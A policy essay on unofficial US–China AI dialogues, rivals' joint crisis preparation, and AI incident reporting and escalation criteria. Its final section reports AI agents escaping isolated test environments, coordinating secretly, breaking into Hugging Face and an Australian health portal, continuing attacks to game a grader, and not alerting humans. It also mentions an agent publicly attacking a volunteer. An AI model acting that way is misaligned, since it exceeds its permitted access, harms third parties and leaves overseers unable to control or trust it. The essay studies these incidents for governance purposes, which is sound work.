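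If the talks made a difference, it was more likely in Beijing. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the statement was harder to obtain than it sounds. In the Arab News version, he explains that the Chinese are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. Chinese experts who had already accepted the principle in private, some with close links to their government, could have told officials that it was harmless. They may well have done so, but no Chinese official has publicly credited them, and only the two governments' internal papers could settle the matter.

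Andrew Forrest, the dialogue's main funder and the Australian founder of the Minderoo Foundation, went further than Kahl. He said at the same webinar that the progress on nuclear weapons came from the publication of a "common glossary". The glossary was not actually common, and it had appeared only 11 weeks before the presidents met.

A participant in the Thailand talks made a similar claim about an earlier summit. He told DefenseScoop that Biden and Xi's November 2023 meeting would probably not have produced results on AI without track two dialogues, because officials needed help with such a complicated subject. This is plausible too, but ChatGPT had come out a year before that meeting, and both leaders would have heard about AI from many people by then.

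The same difficulty will arise with the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026. Three months earlier, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had called for stronger communication about major AI incidents in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). She and her American counterparts may have helped make the agreement possible, or they may have seen that their governments were moving towards it.

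### Pugwash, Dartmouth and Neemrana

The influence of unofficial talks between Cold War scientists is better documented than that of the AI dialogues, which lack a leader's own letter naming them as the source of a proposal. The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought together Soviet and Western scientists to discuss nuclear arms control. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy about a ban on nuclear tests and offered to allow unmanned earthquake detectors on Soviet territory, which could help to reveal secret underground explosions. His letter credited the idea to British scientists at a recent Pugwash meeting in London.

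The letter also shows that a good idea may achieve little. Pugwash had supplied a technical proposal, but Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections by foreigners the Soviet Union would accept alongside the detectors. The treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests out.

Guest and colleagues draw two warnings from histories of Pugwash. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States partly because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans thought too friendly to communism. President Johnson's administration avoided the group because it feared opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. Other critics thought Pugwash too hostile to communism, so impartiality alone would not have satisfied everyone. The scientists also overestimated their ability to put aside national loyalties, although their belief that they could do so seems to have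 helped them keep meeting in bad years.

The Dartmouth Conference, a series of meetings between prominent American and Soviet citizens, began in 1960. Its clearest contribution came after the Soviet Union collapsed, when one of its working groups brought together members of the factions in Tajikistan's civil war. These talks began in March 1993, about a year before official peace talks opened under the United Nations. As with the nuclear statement of 2024, the private talks came first, but they may not have led to the official ones, since exhaustion with the war could explain both.

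Retired Indian and Pakistani diplomats and generals have met since 1991 in the Neemrana dialogue, named after a fort in Rajasthan. They can reach ministers more easily than scientists can, but they have spent their careers defending official positions. The two countries still fought over Kargil in 1999. The planners of that military operation had kept it secret from most of their own government, so retired officials could not reasonably have been expected to stop it. The war is therefore weak evidence about whether the dialogue was useful in other ways.

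### What participants share and what they keep back

Participants share ideas about how things might go wrong more readily than facts about their own forces. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams have discussed how to identify targets, how to apply international law and what could go wrong with training data. They have also compared definitions and said which accidents they fear. When a journalist asked at the webinar how the two militaries' approaches to AI differed, Schneider said nobody there could speak for either military. She added that the American government had already published its policies, but the group was still waiting for China to publish its own.

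The published proposals set similar limits on what rivals should share. Kahl suggested exchanging descriptions of how each side tests its military AI, "not code". The white paper on testing repeatedly allows for secrecy. As with missile launch notices, the aim is to share just enough information for the other side to recognise an accident, without revealing how well a weapon works.

Guest and colleagues worry that scientists who discuss how to make AI safe may also reveal how to make it more powerful, so they advise organisers to keep technical details off the agenda. They also recommend avoiding military uses of AI where possible, because discussing them encourages participants to think about winning. Brookings and Tsinghua have discussed military uses from the beginning. Their experience suggests that avoiding the subject is too cautious for former officials, though it may be right for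 the scientists whom Guest and colleagues had in mind.

### Why officials distrust these talks

David Edelman, an American participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue who has worked in government, accepted in Brookings' July 2026 podcast *From Geneva* that private citizens cannot promise anything. He thought this was useful because governments can take up an idea from unofficial talks or deny all connection with it. He said officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every detail, so they depend on outsiders to do some of that work. He described the dialogue as resting on mutual interest, since the two governments do not trust each other. Xiao Qian, by contrast, has written that rebuilding basic trust is the only way forward, but they have evidently managed to work together without settling this disagreement.

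Useful groundwork should improve the official talks that follow, but the record here is poor. The Brookings–Tsinghua experts had already met nine times when American and Chinese officials held their first meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Yet Ryan Hass of Brookings, another member of the dialogue, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in the same podcast, because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say that the meeting stalled and that future delegations should combine senior officials with technical experts. The private experts understood each other better by then, but they had not passed enough of that understanding on to their governments.

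The two sides may also misjudge whom they are talking to. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American participants have to theirs, as Soviet scientists did at Pugwash. An American may therefore take a Chinese professor's speculation for official policy, while the professor may assume that a former Pentagon official still speaks for the Pentagon. But closer ties also make a message to a professor more likely to reach somebody in power.

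Intelligence services also take an interest in these meetings. Shanahan's anonymous colleague assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, and said he didn't mind because a spy's report would carry the Americans' views to Beijing faster. That helps when the Americans want to send a message, such as their fear of accidents, but not if someone accidentally reveals a weakness in an American weapon or a Chinese scholar gets into trouble at home for speaking too freely. Guest and colleagues add that officials may see such meetings as unauthorised foreign policy and turn against the people who attend them.

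Participants have reason to exaggerate their influence, and Forrest's remark about the glossary shows how easily this happens. But some have been modest about what the talks achieved. Xiao told the webinar that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited", and that new sanctions made it harder to hold meetings. Hass said that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and that progress came in jumps.

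Personal contacts, more than documents, may be the strongest reply to the sceptics. Private experts were able to pass on the Chinese fears that led to General Milley's reassuring call in October 2020 because they already knew people on both sides.

### Who pays and who hosts

These talks depend on a few institutions. The Berggruen Institute and Minderoo paid for the early Brookings–Tsinghua rounds, and the CISS report on Bali mentions only Minderoo. If Forrest lost interest, the organisers would have to find another donor whom neither government regarded as partisan. Pugwash's trouble over Eaton shows why that matters. Government money might be steadier, but governments would find it harder to disown talks they had paid for.

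Losing a host may do more damage than losing a donor, because a new institute would have to rebuild the group of experts involved. Xiao said the Chinese side draws on about 30 experts, who may not be able to attend every round but contribute in other ways, and holds its own internal meetings from time to time. In March 2025 the Trump administration dismissed most of the staff of the United States Institute of Peace, which had funded and organised unofficial dialogues in many countries.

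The pandemic forced Brookings and Tsinghua to move their meetings online only months after the first one, and Meserole thought it a great advantage that the participants had already met in person. A series that stopped for several years would lose that advantage and have to restart among strangers, probably after relations had become bad enough for someone to notice the lack of talks.

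## Rivals that rehearsed for a shock before it came

Most crises that experts discuss in private never happen, so nobody learns whether the discussion would have helped. But a few rivals have prepared together, or tried to, for a particular shock they could see coming. American and Russian officers sat in one room to watch for false missile warnings when the date changed to 2000. Israeli, Jordanian and Palestinian officials practised for a pandemic and an earthquake, and American officials tried for years to get China to plan for a collapse of North Korea. Only influenza has seriously tested any of this preparation.

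### New Year's Eve in Colorado

Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that they would mistake 2000 for 1900 and fail. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000), experts worried that a faulty satellite or radar would report an attack that was not happening, leaving leaders six to ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate. The experts did not think the date error could launch a missile by itself. Time's *A Really Fun Way to Spend New Year's Eve* reported that American specialists were more nervous about Russian equipment than their own.

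Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share early warning data, but talks on the details broke down the next spring, when NATO bombed Serbia, an old ally of Russia. *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* (Kozaryn, 1999) records that the two defence ministers signed an agreement on a temporary centre on 13 September 1999, three and a half months before the year 2000 date change.

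The centre, at an air force base in Colorado Springs, cost $4.5 million. Three American officers, three Russian officers and two American translators worked each shift, with a secure telephone line to Russia. If a screen in Russia showed incoming missiles, commanders there could call their own officers in Colorado to ask what the American screens showed.

All the sensor data came from American satellites and radars. The crews were to share seven facts about a launch: its time and place, the missile's direction, when and where it would land, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several. Russia refused to contribute electronic data, though its officers could pass on information by telephone. Some analysts thought Russia was hiding how far its warning network had decayed since the Soviet Union broke up.

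The Russians therefore saw only what the Americans chose to display, and a government planning an attack might have doctored the display. Suppose Russian commanders saw a warning on their own screens and thought there was a 5% chance that it was real, and that the American display would stay blank in 99% of false alarms. Seeing a blank display would lower their estimate only to about 4% if the Americans could fake one in 80% of real attacks, but to about 1% if they could fake one in 20%. Putting Russian officers in the room probably helped, because people who have watched the same live screens for days are harder to deceive.

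Before midnight on 31 December, the crews detected three Scud missiles that Russia had fired at Chechnya, where it was fighting separatists. The missiles flew less than 500 kilometres, the minimum range the arrangement covered. Detecting them may still have been useful, since Moscow knew what it had fired and could check that the American display was accurate.

The date change caused no false missile alarm, but there might have been none without the centre either. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, had told The Washington Times (1999) that the Pentagon did "not worry" about false reports, although he had good reason to sound calm in public. The centre did show that the two militaries could work together during a serious quarrel. Nineteen Russian officers took part despite the dispute over Chechnya, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects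 Ongoing Tensions*.

The officers hoped the centre would be a trial run for a permanent one in Moscow. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told The Christian Science Monitor (*US and Russia nukes*) that the two countries' sensors together would perform 20 to 70% better than either system alone. But the permanent centre never opened. The two sides may have settled the temporary centre's details in time because negotiators could not postpone its deadline.

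### Salmonella, bird flu and a pandemic

The Middle East Consortium on Infectious Disease Surveillance grew out of a meeting that two American organisations held in November 2002 for health officials and academics from Israel, Jordan and the Palestinian Authority. Leventhal, Ramlawi and colleagues (2013), who include senior officials from all three health ministries, tell its history in *Enhanced Surveillance for Detection and Management of Infectious Diseases*. The consortium started with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning about which no government had much to hide. Laboratories on all sides adopted the same tests, and each health ministry regularly sent reports without patients' names to a data unit in Amman.

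Israeli, Palestinian and Jordanian officials met in Istanbul in December 2005, when the H5N1 bird flu virus had already reached Turkish poultry. They compared their national plans and chose the people each side would call in an outbreak. On 16 March 2006 Israel found the virus in turkeys near the Gaza Strip and immediately called its Palestinian and Jordanian contacts. Six days later an Israeli laboratory found it in samples that Palestinian vets had sent from Gaza. Israeli and Palestinian officials met at the Gaza crossing that day and agreed on common procedures, and Israel supplied protective equipment, antiviral drugs and poison for culling birds. Jordan reported its own outbreak to both neighbours on 24 March.

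Leventhal and colleagues believe this cooperation did a great deal to contain the threat, but they are judging their own work, and others also helped. A World Health Organization (WHO) officer in Gaza told Gavlak, who reported on the consortium in *Catching outbreaks wherever they occur*, that the WHO had made the first contact with Israel about the Gaza outbreak.

The consortium then rehearsed for a human pandemic. After national exercises, 32 participants from the three sides spent 15 hours on a regional tabletop exercise in August 2008, held in Istanbul because of political tensions at home. The organisers, Dausey and Moore (2014), report in *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* that only 59% of participants rated the exercise good or excellent, compared with at least 86% in five single-country exercises. Perhaps people speak less freely about their government's weaknesses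 in front of a rival. But 91% said they now better understood who would do what in a pandemic.

Fighting broke out in Gaza that winter, and the consortium did not meet for several months. In April 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1, began to spread around the world. The three sides held an emergency teleconference on 27 April and met on 1 May at the WHO's office in East Jerusalem. They agreed to coordinate airport and border screening, laboratory tests and what they told the public. They shared daily reports of new cases until 16 July, when the WHO said countries no longer needed to count every case.

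The preparation evidently helped officials communicate, since people who had not met for months arranged a joint response within days. Terence Taylor of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which supported the consortium, said this was because each side had a senior official whom the others knew to call. It is much less clear that the preparation reduced the number of people who fell ill. The virus spread anyway, and nobody seems to have compared the outcome with what would have happened without the consortium. International rules also required Israel and Jordan to report outbreaks to the WHO, but the Palestinian Authority was not a party to those rules, so the consortium probably added most there. Its members exchanged data again during COVID-19, according to *Review of Israel's action and response during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

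### Planning for an earthquake

Israel and Jordan also prepared for an earthquake that could hit both countries. A three-year project that ended in November 2012 produced joint procedures for natural disasters and trained 14 Jordanian graduates in emergency medicine, according to the United Nations' *Israel, Jordan and Palestine*.

That month, two teams of eight, each with both Israelis and Jordanians, searched an Israeli university campus for 22 students playing casualties. Simon, Adini and colleagues (2014) describe the exercise in *The Race to Save Lives*. The team that could read Facebook and Twitter posts with clues to the casualties' locations found 21 of them, in an average of 27 minutes. The other team found 19, in an average of 40 minutes. The exercise was a small test of social media rather than of cooperation between rivals. Both teams were mixed, so the result can't show whether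 working with foreigners slowed anyone down.

Simon, Aharonson-Daniel and colleagues (2015) consulted 28 experts to develop the joint procedure for using social media after an earthquake, and at least 75% of them agreed on 26 of the 30 proposed items (*Cross-border emergency coordination and communications using social media*). The procedure relies on people switching to whatever channel still works when the usual ones fail. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) describes the same pattern among AI agents.

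The Palestinians took part in a broader effort that the UN's humanitarian office began in 2013 and the European Union later funded. DMAT Consulting's *Professional Dialogue Exercise PDEX-JIP (Layman Report 3)* (2023) records that the Palestinian Civil Defence led the drafting of common principles for Jordan, Israel and the Palestinians, although it lacked the trucks, equipment and warehouses to respond to a disaster itself. In January 2023, officials in Amman, Ramallah and Tel Aviv worked through the same imaginary earthquake at the same time. In the scenario, Jordan escaped serious damage and had to help foreign aid reach the other two. A field exercise followed in March.

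Rivals ran into political trouble even when planning for an imaginary earthquake. Rinaldi (2022) interviewed twelve people for *Regional Cross-border Disaster Collaboration* and found that the parties struggled to agree on the scenario and on what information to exchange. Restrictions on movement and the unequal power of the three sides made the work harder. It helped that the parties saw the organisers as neutral.

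No earthquake as large as the one rehearsed seems to have hit the area since, so the procedures remain untested. Seven months after the field exercise, Hamas attacked Israel and a far longer war began in Gaza.

### The collapse that Beijing would not discuss

If North Korea's government collapsed, American special forces would try to seize its nuclear weapons before anyone could use or sell them. Chinese troops would probably cross the border too, to control refugees and secure the same weapons. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Evolving North Korea Strategy* (2018) cites the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro's calculation that advancing 50 kilometres would give China about 44% of the priority nuclear sites, and advancing 100 kilometres would give it all of them. American and Chinese troops could therefore reach the same site without an agreement about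 who should enter it.

For years China refused to discuss a possible North Korean collapse with the United States. In The Guardian Nigeria's *China listens to US contingencies on North Korea*, China specialist Bonnie Glaser said Beijing thought a collapse was unlikely in the near term and feared that North Korea would find out about the talks and become hostile. In *A Tillerson Slip Offers a Peek Into Secret Planning on North Korea*, a New York Times report carried by WRAL, former American officials said that Beijing would also have lost its remaining leverage over the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, if the talks had leaked.

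Russia could admit to the meetings in Colorado while withholding its data, but China had to hide that it was meeting at all, because even a conversation with no military details would show that it was planning for the end of an ally's government. China had reason to fear leaks, since WikiLeaks had already published an American cable about a 2010 lunch at which a South Korean official predicted that North Korea would collapse within three years of the death of its leader, Kim Jong Il. Kim died in 2011, and the government survived.

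Beijing's position seemed to soften in 2017, as North Korea tested more powerful missiles. In August General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, visited a Chinese army camp about 120 miles from the North Korean border. The two militaries' joint staffs also agreed to hold regular talks on managing crises, and first met that November.

In December Secretary of State Rex Tillerson told a public conference in Washington that American and Chinese officials had discussed how to secure North Korea's nuclear weapons. He added that the United States had assured China that any American troops who entered the North would withdraw south of the 38th parallel, roughly the present border, once conditions allowed.

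China's foreign ministry would not confirm this and told reporters to ask Tillerson what he meant. Wang Dong of Peking University doubted that China had taken part willingly. He thought the Americans had simply stated their position, and said "we couldn't just grab someone's lips and stop them from talking". If he was right, China heard an American promise but the two sides agreed on nothing. The promise was also easy to make and not binding, although Chinese planners might have found it useful to know what the Americans said they intended.

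Tillerson's disclosure was the kind Beijing had feared. A State Department official said the remarks were deliberate, and Wang thought they were meant to pressure North Korea. Making the talks public may have done that, but it gave Chinese officials another reason to avoid such talks.

By late 2018, the congressional commission had found no evidence that the commands that would send troops had discussed their plans with each other. China and North Korea had repaired their relations by then. Cha noted in *North Korea's nuclear arsenal is becoming China's strategic dagger* that neither country's media mentioned denuclearisation when Xi and Kim met again in late 2026. Beijing probably has even less reason to risk talks about those plans now that it has closer ties to protect.

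### When nobody caused the shock

| Shock | Scenario | Data shared | Agreed response | Did it come? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date change, 2000 | Computer faults cause a false missile warning | Seven facts about each launch, from American sensors | Officers consult each other and inform Moscow | The date came, but no false alarm | The crews watched together; the permanent centre never opened |
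| Influenza | An outbreak crosses borders | Laboratory results and new cases | Call named contacts; coordinate culling, tests and screening | Yes, in 2006 and 2009 | The three sides shared reports and supplies; the effect on illness is unknown |
| Earthquake | A major earthquake in the region | Damage, needs and resources | Help each other and let foreign aid through | Apparently not | The procedures remain untested |
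| North Korean collapse | Foreign troops enter to secure nuclear weapons | Very little, as far as anyone has disclosed | An American promise to withdraw, with no known Chinese reply | No | Talks apparently never reached the commanders concerned |

The centre in Colorado and the disease consortium each dealt with a narrow subject and shared facts that were fairly safe to reveal. Each side also benefited if the other coped well, because bird flu in Gaza threatened Israeli farms and a false alarm in Moscow could have killed millions of Americans. The people involved met before the shock and did not have to settle any wider dispute first.

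It also mattered that neither side had caused the shock. An Israeli vet who reports sick turkeys isn't admitting fault, and a Palestinian vet has little reason to suspect a trick. But after a missile goes astray, the government that knows most about what happened is also the suspect. The influenza exercises never required anyone to prove that an attack was an accident, so their success provides little evidence about whether rivals could do that.

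The consortium's members stopped meeting for months over Israel's military operation in Gaza, but then cooperated within days when the shock was a virus. The American and Russian talks on early warning also broke down over the bombing of Serbia and revived for the date change. These comparisons are rough, because war damages trust and also makes travel and meetings harder.

An outside shock is not always enough to make rivals cooperate, as the case of North Korea shows. Its government could collapse without any push from Washington or Beijing, but each would still worry that the other would use the chaos to gain territory or influence. An epidemic gives neighbours much less to compete over. An American strike might also bring the government down, and China would then be dealing with a shock its rival had caused.

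Rivals also choose what to rehearse, and probably pick subjects on which they already find it easy to cooperate. Some of the consortium's success may therefore come from choosing disease as its subject rather than from its exercises. Named contacts and practised decisions should still save time when one side is to blame for a shock, such as an accident with its AI systems. But a rehearsal for that kind of shock would also need one team to explain what it had done and the other to decide whether to believe it.

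## What AI incidents and AI crisis exercises show

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that their operator had not meant them to enter. Agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and these ran on models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. In two cases, at Hugging Face and at an Australian government health portal, OpenAI learned only afterwards what its agents had done.

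### Two break-ins

In July OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on very hard tasks found ways to message each other, got online and looked for the answers elsewhere. Starting on 10 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and data. According to Simon, an outside investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the intrusion. A handful considered alerting a person, but none did.

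When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI had not realised that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate odd activity on its own network, and the next day its staff connected that activity to the break-in. It had told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July.

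OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. When the agents' activity knocked out an internal service on 4 July, the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They repaired the service and the tests resumed. The Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 involved a similar failure, in which one office had information that another needed.

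The Australian breach came first but took much longer to surface. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get into one health agency's data. It then got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved some files that were not public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

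| Step | Hugging Face | Australian health portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | From 10 July | 19 June |
| Victim notices by itself | Yes, and announces it on 16 July | No |
| OpenAI identifies its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |

OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first read the message during a routine check almost 36 hours later, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. That same day, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. By then, some government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready.

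The prime minister's office learned of the breach three months after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to email Australia, and the news then took nine days to reach the office through the Australian government. A better channel could have shortened only the last two periods. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned to send partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. An agreed form with blanks, like those the nuclear risk centres use, would have let OpenAI report what it knew in August and leave the rest empty.

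Simon sees a failure of coordination among the organisations as well as among the agents. His study covers the Hugging Face break-in and an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to a disused German-language programming wiki. News of both reached the public late and unevenly, he writes, and there was no agreed standard for what OpenAI should disclose. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face case, but they worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI also asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune. That period leaves out the warnings in May and the week when OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents, so the public account of who knew what depends mainly on the company.

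Simon proposes that AI companies, cloud providers and regulators write a joint procedure that defines a reportable incident, requires a record of the evidence to be preserved and sets terms for outsiders to examine it. His model is the Israeli–Jordanian earthquake procedure, which he helped develop. The comparison is only partly useful because an AI company, unlike Israel or Jordan in an earthquake, may have caused the incident and may also hold most of the evidence.

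### How an AI incident differs from a stray missile

The government that has to explain a stray missile also owns the missile. Similarly, Kennedy could ask his own air force about the U-2 that strayed over Chukotka. In the Australian case, however, a private company knew what had happened and wrote to a foreign agency itself. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Chinese officials would have had to decide whether this was a failed test or American espionage, and the officials answering the hotline in Washington might not have known either.

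The origin of an AI incident is also harder to trace than that of a missile, which radar can roughly locate. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a piece of software. Its operator and the model it ran on remain unidentified. The paper also describes a deliberate case, in which hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's model Claude to spy on important infrastructure in several countries. A victim who sees only the break-in could easily confuse an accident with an attack.

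It is also hard to infer motive from behaviour. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. Many of them already had the correct answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly expected the grading program to check how they had found the answer. An investigator looking at stolen credentials would be unlikely to guess this.

The agents found exposed login details on 10 July and had wide access inside Hugging Face two days later. That is much slower than a missile, which leaves only minutes to respond, but much faster than OpenAI's response. An agent's activity is also hard to detect from outside. A rival's satellites can detect a missile launch, but nobody outside OpenAI could see its tests running. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that the Australian government's systems did not detect the access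 to the portal when it happened.

All this makes silence harder to interpret. In the earlier radar station example, silence alarmed Suria because an honest Norland nearly always sent evidence after an accident. If a company's AI agent caused the damage, Norland's government might seldom know enough to send evidence promptly, so Suria could infer very little from silence, even if the line worked perfectly. But Suria might assume Norland knew, treat the silence as a sign of guilt and retaliate for something Norland's leaders had not yet heard about.

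Some harm from AI also doesn't begin with a single event. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because such harm is always present, a trigger based on its existence would go off either constantly or never. They suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal rise in the rate of harm. Companies would need to measure the same harms in the same way, which they do not yet do.

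### Ten incidents and eight criteria

A trigger is useful only if it goes off for the right events. Gomez and colleagues wrote a set of criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten incidents. An assessor asks the following questions in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for instance because it is military?
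3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or did the developer lose control? Any of these calls for immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
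6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The assessor may escalate the incident, discard it or send an alert. Escalation means that governments should coordinate a response, while an alert lets them share information or help. Of the ten incidents, Gomez and colleagues escalated five, sent alerts for two and discarded three.

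The five escalated cases were the Chinese-linked espionage, sexualised deepfakes, psychological harm to chatbot users, Russian influence campaigns, and a Russian-linked effort to plant propaganda in AI companies' training data. The alerts concerned the agent that attacked the software volunteer and an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. An alleged ricin plot in India was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets fell outside the scope. The last case concerned OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, but AI had not caused the attack.

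The military exclusion matters most for rival governments. Gomez and colleagues defer to existing legal exemptions rather than recommending the exclusion. A US–China channel that copied this approach would not cover an AI-enabled weapon accidentally killing a pilot, the scenario that American and Chinese experts had played through together.

### One case through the gates

The deepfakes show how the criteria apply to a harm with no single starting point. Thousands of people, acting independently, used the AI model Grok's image generator to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak, they made about 6,700 an hour.

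The case met the first two criteria because AI helped cause the harm and no exemption applied. It did not meet the third because it involved no weapon, stolen model or loss of control. Under the fourth, the assessors grouped the pictures because the pictures shared a cause. Gomez and colleagues say that a single picture might score 2 or 3 for severity, but that millions together reach 4 or 5. A case at that level is escalated if containing it also requires international coordination.

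Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they write that the deepfakes did not reach level 4 in any category of harm under the scale's numerical definitions. The case scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for adding them up. The psychological harm case had the same problem. Both results therefore seem to rest on the assessors' judgement that the total harm was severe, and another team following the written scale could have reached a different answer.

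### What the stress test found

Gomez and colleagues used the cases to look for design faults in existing rules, including the European Union's AI Act and a Californian law on advanced AI, SB 53. One fault is requiring reports only after harm is confirmed. Under their reading of SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only after it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may detect the theft but be unable to see what the thief does next. The World Health Organization, by contrast, requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The Australian breach did no known physical harm, so a rule that applied only after injuries would not have required OpenAI to report it.

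Existing rules also judge incidents one at a time, which misses harm that accumulates. Some use thresholds that are hard to apply, such as an infringement of "fundamental rights", which a developer cannot readily measure. SB 53's thresholds are clear (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), but a breach that harmed 10,000 users less severely would fall below them. The EU's financial rules come closer to what Gomez and colleagues want. They set several smaller thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption, and require firms to group incidents that share a cause. Finally, existing rules treat every harm as a separate event, which leaves out the continuing harm to chatbot users.

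This is a useful audit of the rules but a weak test of the criteria, because it covers only ten cases and Gomez and colleagues chose the cases, designed the framework and decided how it applied. They accept that other assessors might disagree and suggest exercises with a wider group. They also did not run hundreds of minor incidents through the criteria to count false alarms. That count would matter a great deal to two rivals, whose officials might stop reading the messages if too many were false alarms.

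The break-ins of 2026 would be another good test of the criteria. OpenAI's agents had escaped its controls, so the third criterion appears to call for immediate escalation. But the agent that attacked the software volunteer also acted without instructions, and Gomez and colleagues gave that case only an alert. Two governments using the same list could therefore disagree about whether control had been lost. They would also need someone to report the incident to them, and Gomez and colleagues point out that the developers who can see most dangers first have the least incentive to report them. OpenAI did not know enough to report the break-ins in June and early July.

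### Playing an AI emergency

Tabletop exercises can show how officials respond to such uncertainty. In April 2025, people attending a technology symposium in Washington took part in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) exercise, playing American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. The scenario began with ambiguous intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system. It later added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most mental work).

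The players discussed how to check the intelligence, what response would be proportionate and how to contain the system. One of them, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the events, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. The organisers concluded that current crisis responses may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI. Their published account leaves out what any team decided, whether the American and Chinese players contacted each other, and whether a message changed anyone's mind. Huang's remark is evidence that one participant felt unprepared, but not that an agreed procedure would have helped.

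The scenario's players also started with a report that something might be wrong, an advantage the Australian government lacked. Services Australia learned of its breach from an email that arrived nearly three months late. Organisers could make the exercise more realistic by starting with a tip sent to a public inbox by a company that does not yet know the cause, and counting the hours until someone with authority reads it. They could then run it again with a named contact and an agreed form.

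In October 2025 the Hoover Institution held a public panel of experts on how AI might calm or worsen a crisis between the United States and China. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs the Brookings–Tsinghua games, moderated it. Nobody had to make a decision, so the panel did not test behaviour as a crisis exercise would.

### What responders must be able to do

One possible answer to Huang's doubt about writing a plan for every emergency is to plan for abilities that would help in many of them. Britain's experience with pandemics shows why. Influenza topped its list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the people preparing for it did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does not require governments to guess which AI crisis is most likely.

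They first build a varied collection of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, they choose three yes-or-no questions and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For cyberattacks, they ask whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people have the dangerous capability, and whether an AI system acted without human approval. This guards against a collection that only reflects current fears. For example, 12 of the 15 emergency scenarios in an American set from the 2000s were about terrorism.

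They then list capabilities a government might need, such as containing a deployed AI system, and judge each one against each scenario. Raters first answer yes or no to whether the capability is applicable, whether a competent government could deploy it without special preparation, and whether it is necessary because nothing could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3. Each scenario also has a severity score from 1 to 3, where 3 means a threat to human existence.

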